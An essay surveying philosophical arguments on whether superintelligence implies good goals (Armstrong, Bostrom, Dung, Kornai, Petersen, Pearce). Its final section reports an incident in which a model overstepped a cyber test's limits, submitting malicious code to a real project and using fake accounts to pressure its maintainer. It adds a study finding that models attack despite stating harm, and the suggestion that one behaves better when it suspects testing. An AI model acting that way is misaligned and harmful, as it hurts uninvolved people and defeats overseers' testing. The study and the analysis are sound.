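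Armstrong's argument for the narrower thesis starts with AIXI, Hutter's ideal but unbuildable agent. Suppose such a super-agent, with some goal *G*, tried to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve *G*. If it succeeded, the result would be a highly intelligent, physically possible agent with that goal. The designer can be impossible because the question is only whether its design could exist.

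Someone who denies the thesis must therefore name a goal *G* for which the super-agent would fail. According to Armstrong, they must also accept that:

- a human society would fail to design an efficient AI with goal *G*, even with a million years and huge resources;
- no pattern of training by reward could produce one, and no evolutionary pressure could either;
- a rich society that was highly motivated to achieve *G* itself could not do so.

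Armstrong thinks these are all extraordinarily strong claims, and he finds the last the least believable, given what we know of human nature. He acknowledges that they all follow from denying that any efficient agent with goal *G* can exist, so they are not independent arguments, but they make it harder to deny the thesis casually. The case of the designers is the most telling. In a footnote, Armstrong imagines that a powerful being threatens to destroy them unless they build an AI with goal *G*, and promises never to use it. The designers would have strong reason to try, and it is difficult to say what would stop them.

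The last case is weaker than he suggests, because a defender of the thesis needs an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. A society that makes paperclips under threat shows that intelligent people can pursue paperclips efficiently, but its final goal is to survive, and it would presumably stop when the threat ended.

Armstrong thinks his arguments about AIs that people could actually build make the thesis more likely but don't prove it. Some designs contain an explicit formula that scores outcomes, and the AI picks the action it expects to score best. Engineers could replace the formula without changing the rest of the AI, so the thesis is trivially true for these designs. Neural networks have no such separate part, and Armstrong treats them as a harder case. One of his arguments is that human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, so if people can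 build a humanlike AI at all, they could probably give it any goal that some human has had.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a paperclip maker could master human moral philosophy to deceive people without ever using it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he writes. "I deny that it's trivial." He rejects a practical version of the thesis. He argues that anyone who accepts that version cannot regard education and knowledge as ways to make people morally better.

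As evidence, he says that the academics who supported the Nazis were mostly mediocrities, with the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions. Armstrong also cites scientists but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. His examples range from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate and Nazi, and Shirō Ishii, who led Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. Both could be right, because a few brilliant villains are enough to show that intelligence and cruelty can go together, while a shortage of them would suggest that the combination is uncommon in humans. How common it would be in machines depends on how people make them.

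Goertzel pressed this point in 2015. He noted, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence*, that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, and that human intentions, technical limits and training will constrain those goals. If a million final goals are possible but builders would only ever produce ten, safety depends on whether those ten are dangerous, and the orthogonality thesis could be true but irrelevant. Bales and colleagues advise people who warn of power-seeking AI, and some of their critics, to say more about which goals are likely.

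Bostrom had partly anticipated this. In a footnote, he wrote that his thesis implies that most combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. He also suggested ways to predict a particular machine's goals. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they make it by copying a human brain into software, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.

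But Bostrom also wrote that a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi is probably technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. The orthogonality thesis does not support this engineering claim. Even if true, the claim would not show that the pi machine is more likely to be built, because developers have far more reason to attempt the harder task.

However, designers' good intentions may not be enough. Bales and colleagues describe a program whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning. In another experiment, a system learned to collect apples, avoid monsters, and pick up shields to protect itself. When researchers put it where there were no monsters, it kept wasting effort on shields. Neither system was dangerous, but in both cases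 the designers' intentions were a poor guide to what the system pursued.

In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung gives tentative reasons to think the orthogonality thesis would hold for a superintelligence made by methods close to modern machine learning, especially learning from rewards. He expects that such a system would usually keep a harmful final goal once it had one, however good it was at moral judgment. This leaves open how often training would produce a harmful goal.

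Armstrong thought the orthogonality thesis was useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they must work carefully to instil the goals they value. Fox had given his audience almost the same advice in 2010. Armstrong wrote that a specific team will build the first advanced systems, using specific methods and probably aiming at a small part of the space of goals. The team may miss its target, or may hit it exactly and find out later that it wanted something else.

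## Would a superintelligence discover moral truths and act on them?

Giving a machine the wrong goal would pose little danger if the machine could work out a better one and switch to it. Some philosophers think this might happen because of moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If it is a fact that killing people for their atoms is wrong, a mind far better than ours at discovering facts should discover that one too.

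To get from there to a machine that behaves well takes four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent will discover them.
3. Grasping a moral truth gives an agent a motive to act on it.
4. That motive outweighs the agent's other goals.

Realism is only the first of these premises. If it is false, a paperclip-making machine that studied ethics would learn only what people believe. If the second is false, moral truths exist but the machine may never learn them, perhaps because learning them takes something besides intelligence, such as having felt pain. If the third is false, the machine could know that killing is wrong but have no motivation to avoid it, just as someone can know the rules of cricket and have no wish to play. And if the fourth is false, it could have some motivation to spare people and make paperclips anyway, as Bostrom pointed out. Humans sometimes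 fail in this last way: *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a forum essay replying to the economist Scott Sumner, observes that most people seem aware of the ethical worries about factory-farmed chickens but respond mainly to what the alternatives cost.

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström made a version of this argument in 2018, and Dung shows that its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

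Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. They think moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh that motivation. A paperclip maker might be neither normal nor rational in the required sense.

If all four premises are true, the machine would do what is right, but that may not be good for humans. An essay published by Oxford University Press (2015) imagines superintelligences discovering a God or a cosmic purpose and being so changed by the knowledge that they freely abandon their earlier goals. It calls the assumption that such minds would be friendly to us "tempting". The reply to Sumner gives a probability of over 90% that agents who cooperate under an ethical system at least as advanced as ours will dominate the world. Its author is much less sure that these agents will cooperate with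 humans, and can imagine AIs treating people as zoo animals, safe but not very happy.

### Hume, Kant and a proof that agents must respect each other

In 2010 Chalmers traced the disagreement to two views of reason. On Hume's view, a system can have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. On Immanuel Kant's view, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational agent is fully moral. If Kant was right and more intelligent systems are also more rational, then machines that become far more intelligent should also become far more moral.

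Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He noted that intelligence and rationality might not always go together, and that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. He also doubted that pointing to a design that keeps goals separate from reasoning was enough to establish Hume's view. Such designs are possible, at least for limited systems, but it isn't obvious that every AI will have one, or that humans do. He also saw a drawback to the Kantian view that its supporters may overlook, which is that if reasoning can change a machine's values, it can also change the good values that its designers gave it.

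The computer scientist András Kornai tried to turn the Kantian hope into a guarantee. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, relied on an argument that the philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978. Gewirth addressed anyone who acts for a purpose and can reason, and tried to show that they contradict themselves unless they respect the freedom and well-being of other such agents. In outline, the agent has to reason like this:

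1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, by my own standard.
3. I cannot act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. Other agents can say the same, so every agent has this right.

This argument would bind a paperclip maker simply because the machine has a purpose. It doesn't depend on discoverable moral facts or a desire to be good. Kornai claimed that, if proved without error, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any machine able to understand the argument.

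The paperclip maker could probably accept the first four steps. Kornai notes that they resemble Omohundro's point that an agent with almost any goal will want to survive and stay free to act. The fifth step is harder to accept. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't conclude that her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. The machine can likewise need its freedom without thinking that anyone owes it that freedom, so it need not claim a right that it would then have to extend to others. Gewirth knew of this objection and argued against it at length, but many philosophers remain unconvinced. Kai Nielsen wrote in 1984 that the conclusion had to be wrong and that the task was to find the mistake.

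Kornai didn't treat the matter as settled, and proposed that researchers translate Gewirth's argument, which runs to 380 pages in full, into formal logic and have a computer check it. He wanted a safeguard that would fail at most once in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. He thought no physical barrier could come close, since physicists know even their best-measured quantities to only about 12 digits. Ordinary mathematical reasoning isn't reliable enough either. From three known errors among at most three million papers, he estimated that mathematics and physics have at least one error per million papers.

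Even if Gewirth's proof succeeded, it would show only that killing people is inconsistent, and inconsistent agents often kill people. Kornai compares the proof to the theorem that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, but that theorem limits every machine, however clever, because it makes the outcome impossible. Kornai concedes much of this. He says the pain of contradicting oneself is "relatively mild", and he expects machines, like humans who know they shouldn't eat the cheesecake, to sometimes have drives that conflict with their principles. He also repeats the philosopher Robert Nozick's worry that one can offer only rational reasons for being rational, which won't move an agent that doesn't mind being called irrational.

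Kornai hoped to close this gap by proving a further theorem, that no system of logic can prove more than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. Machines that rejected the principle would then be worse reasoners, and better ones would restrain them. He calls this speculative. It also relies on the same assumption as Hall and Waser, a society of machines in which no single one is stronger than all the others.

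A further difficulty is that the machine has to recognise humans as agents. People who would never harm a dog put earthworms on fishhooks, and a superintelligence might regard humans as those people regard earthworms. Kornai suggests building recognition of humans deep into the machine, or proving that any agent ought to have it. The first option is a form of engineered benevolence, which Fox and Shulman had recommended.

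Kornai still held the view in April 2025. In his slides for a talk, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) wrote that it would not be hard to turn large language models into "players" that set their own goals. A player has to declare itself one, and by doing so it submits to Gewirth's principle. But a language model can produce that declaration as easily as any other sentence, so the declaration is weak evidence of how the model will act.

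### Petersen on machines that must learn their goals

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) began by pointing out that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, an engineering problem that Bostrom also took seriously. The goal doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips that snap at a touch, or clips with no paper left to hold and nobody to use them. A machine that made only useful paperclips would be much less dangerous, since it would need to keep some people and some paper.

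Nobody can write down all the answers in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is. To learn, it needs a standard for recognizing its mistakes, which leads to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine corrects its paperclip goal by some deeper standard, then that standard was its real final goal all along, and if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes that the machine judge possible goals by coherence, meaning how well they fit with one another and with its beliefs. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

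He then argues that a coherent agent must treat its future self as a partner. His example is Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street invented to examine Parfit's case of indifference to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with odd tastes.

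For software, the boundary between one agent and another is even less clear, because programs can copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their personalities. Bostrom had suggested that it might be better to identify such agents by the goals they pass on, which he called "teleological threads". Petersen extends these threads back to the machine's designers. They directed the paperclip maker towards their goal, just as it directs its successors, so he argues that it should consult their intentions when working out what its goal is. It will see that they wanted clips for holding paper. The designers' goals in turn have no sharp boundary with other people's, so even a machine built by a mad scientist would end up looking for a policy that fits everyone's goals together, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

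The argument is weakest where it moves from successors back to designers. A paperclip maker has a reason to care what its successors want, because their goals affect how many paperclips there will be. Its designers' intentions give it no such reason, unless its goal is already to do what they meant. Similarly, a daughter can understand that her parents raised her to run the family shop and still become a dentist. The lack of a sharp line between two agents also doesn't mean there is no difference between them. Petersen grants that coherence alone is probably not enough, since a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want as much suffering as possible.

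Petersen's argument works better as a suggestion for designers. A machine that is unsure of its goal, and treats human intentions as evidence about it, might well become more helpful as it learned more, but someone would have to build it that way. Petersen also admits an exception for goals simple enough to program exactly. He thinks we would be in serious trouble if engineers specified a paperclip's alloy, shape and size to a fine tolerance, and a machine could become superintelligent while pursuing only that goal.

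He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because several plausible claims would all have to be true. If the six steps in his summary were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82% to give that result (0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30). An 82% probability is generous for the step from a machine's successors to its designers.

### Does understanding include caring?

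David Pearce, a philosopher who advocates using technology to abolish suffering, argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* that a mind that fully understood other minds would have to care about them. He accepts that sociopaths know their victims suffer, but says this knowledge is incomplete because sociopaths don't represent what the suffering is like. His model for full understanding is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel on their own bodies the touch they see on someone else's. He thinks a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would feel everyone's pain as its own, so it could not wantonly hurt anyone.

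A reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected in 2019 that this assumes the machine understands others as humans do, by reusing the parts of the mind with which it understands itself. A machine might feel nothing when it predicts that a person will scream. Pearce already allows for machines without feelings, and grants that somebody could program one to fill the universe with either bliss or misery. So his claim covers only superintelligences that have feelings, and one without them could still plan well enough to kill everyone. One with feelings might not be safe either, since Pearce says that it might rearrange a person's matter into "a blissful smart angel".

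A less demanding claim is that intelligence and moral thinking develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. Dung also discusses Müller and Cannon (not the Lincoln Cannon who summarised Fox's lecture), who argued in 2022 that a superintelligence should be able to ask whether its goals make sense, since humans can.

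Dung grants that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and be fully able to reconsider its goals. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that it might not want to reconsider them. In a plain-language summary of his paper, Dung gives the reason that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it already has, which is also why Gandhi refused the pill.

This reply works against anyone who infers good motives from good moral judgment. It is weaker against Railton if the sensitivity he describes already includes being moved by what one notices. The question would then be how minds actually develop, and evidence from psychopaths has little bearing on machines. The reply also depends on the premise that only existing goals can give an agent a reason to change its goals, which a Kantian would deny.

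Humans seem to revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations. One is that our final goals may actually be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. The other is that humans may differ from AI systems. The first explanation may concede too much, because a hunger striker still wants food but chooses not to eat. If a machine's goal of making paperclips were like hunger, the machine could keep the goal forever and still stop making paperclips.

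Dung's best argument is his answer to Häggström. Strong internalists have long had to explain amoralists, people who can correctly say what is right but feel no inclination to do it. They usually reply that amoralists are not making genuine moral judgments. Amoralists may be using "wrong" to mean what other people call wrong, or may not fully grasp the concept. The same reply applies to a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies that this machine did not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, but it does not rule out such a machine.

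The second and third premises of the argument from realism are therefore hard to defend together. If a moral judgment only has to be correct, intelligence may well be enough to produce one, but the judgment need not motivate anybody. If a judgment has to motivate to count as moral, intelligence may not be enough to produce one. The realist can reply that an unmoved machine is missing a fact, and that a superintelligence misses nothing. But then the realist must show that missing this fact would make the machine worse at prediction and planning. Dung similarly asks opponents of the orthogonality thesis to show that an agent needs particular final goals to acquire particular abilities.

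He thinks current training methods suggest the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and designers can train powerful systems on rewards as trivial as a video-game score. If the reward fixes the system's goal, goals and skill are largely independent. Dung notes, however, that training fails if rewards come too rarely, and that nobody knows whether just any reward could produce the broad competence of a superintelligence. Some researchers also doubt that systems trained purely by imitating examples have goals at all. And a system may learn to value something other than its reward, as the one that kept collecting useless shields apparently did. That makes its goal harder to predict, but it is no reason to expect a moral goal.

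### A model that gave the right answer and attacked anyway

Researchers can now test whether a model's judgments about harm guide its conduct. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and ran without the company's usual cyber safeguards, and in nine of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

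AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue from each version, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task. After about four additions, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run with all 16.

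When the researchers gave the model the 16 pieces of information and also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. It seems to have responded far more to that instruction than to the information that somebody would get hurt.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this mismatch depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models.

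A trained model's correct answer about harm is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task, but this does not refute internalism. The researchers asked about harm and permission, not about right and wrong, and the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. While attacking, Mythos 5 often reasoned on bad evidence that the maintainer was simulated. It commonly took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who used such assistants would have the same file. An internalist could say that the model never sincerely judged, as it acted, that it was hurting anyone. The study also does not show what a superintelligence would do. Someone who expects wisdom to bring goodness can say that Mythos 5 reasoned badly and that a wiser mind would reason better.

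Newer models attacked less, which might seem to be early support for that hope. Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, did not attack in any of the runs the researchers analysed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. In an earlier assessment, Anthropic had found that biased reasoning was declining across its models and suggested that changes in training were responsible. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from Opus 5.5 suspecting more often that its alignment was being tested. If Anthropic is right, designers made the model better behaved, as Fox and Shulman said they would have to. The model would instead resemble Fox's cashier, who doesn't steal while the camera is on, if the improvement came from its suspicion of being tested.
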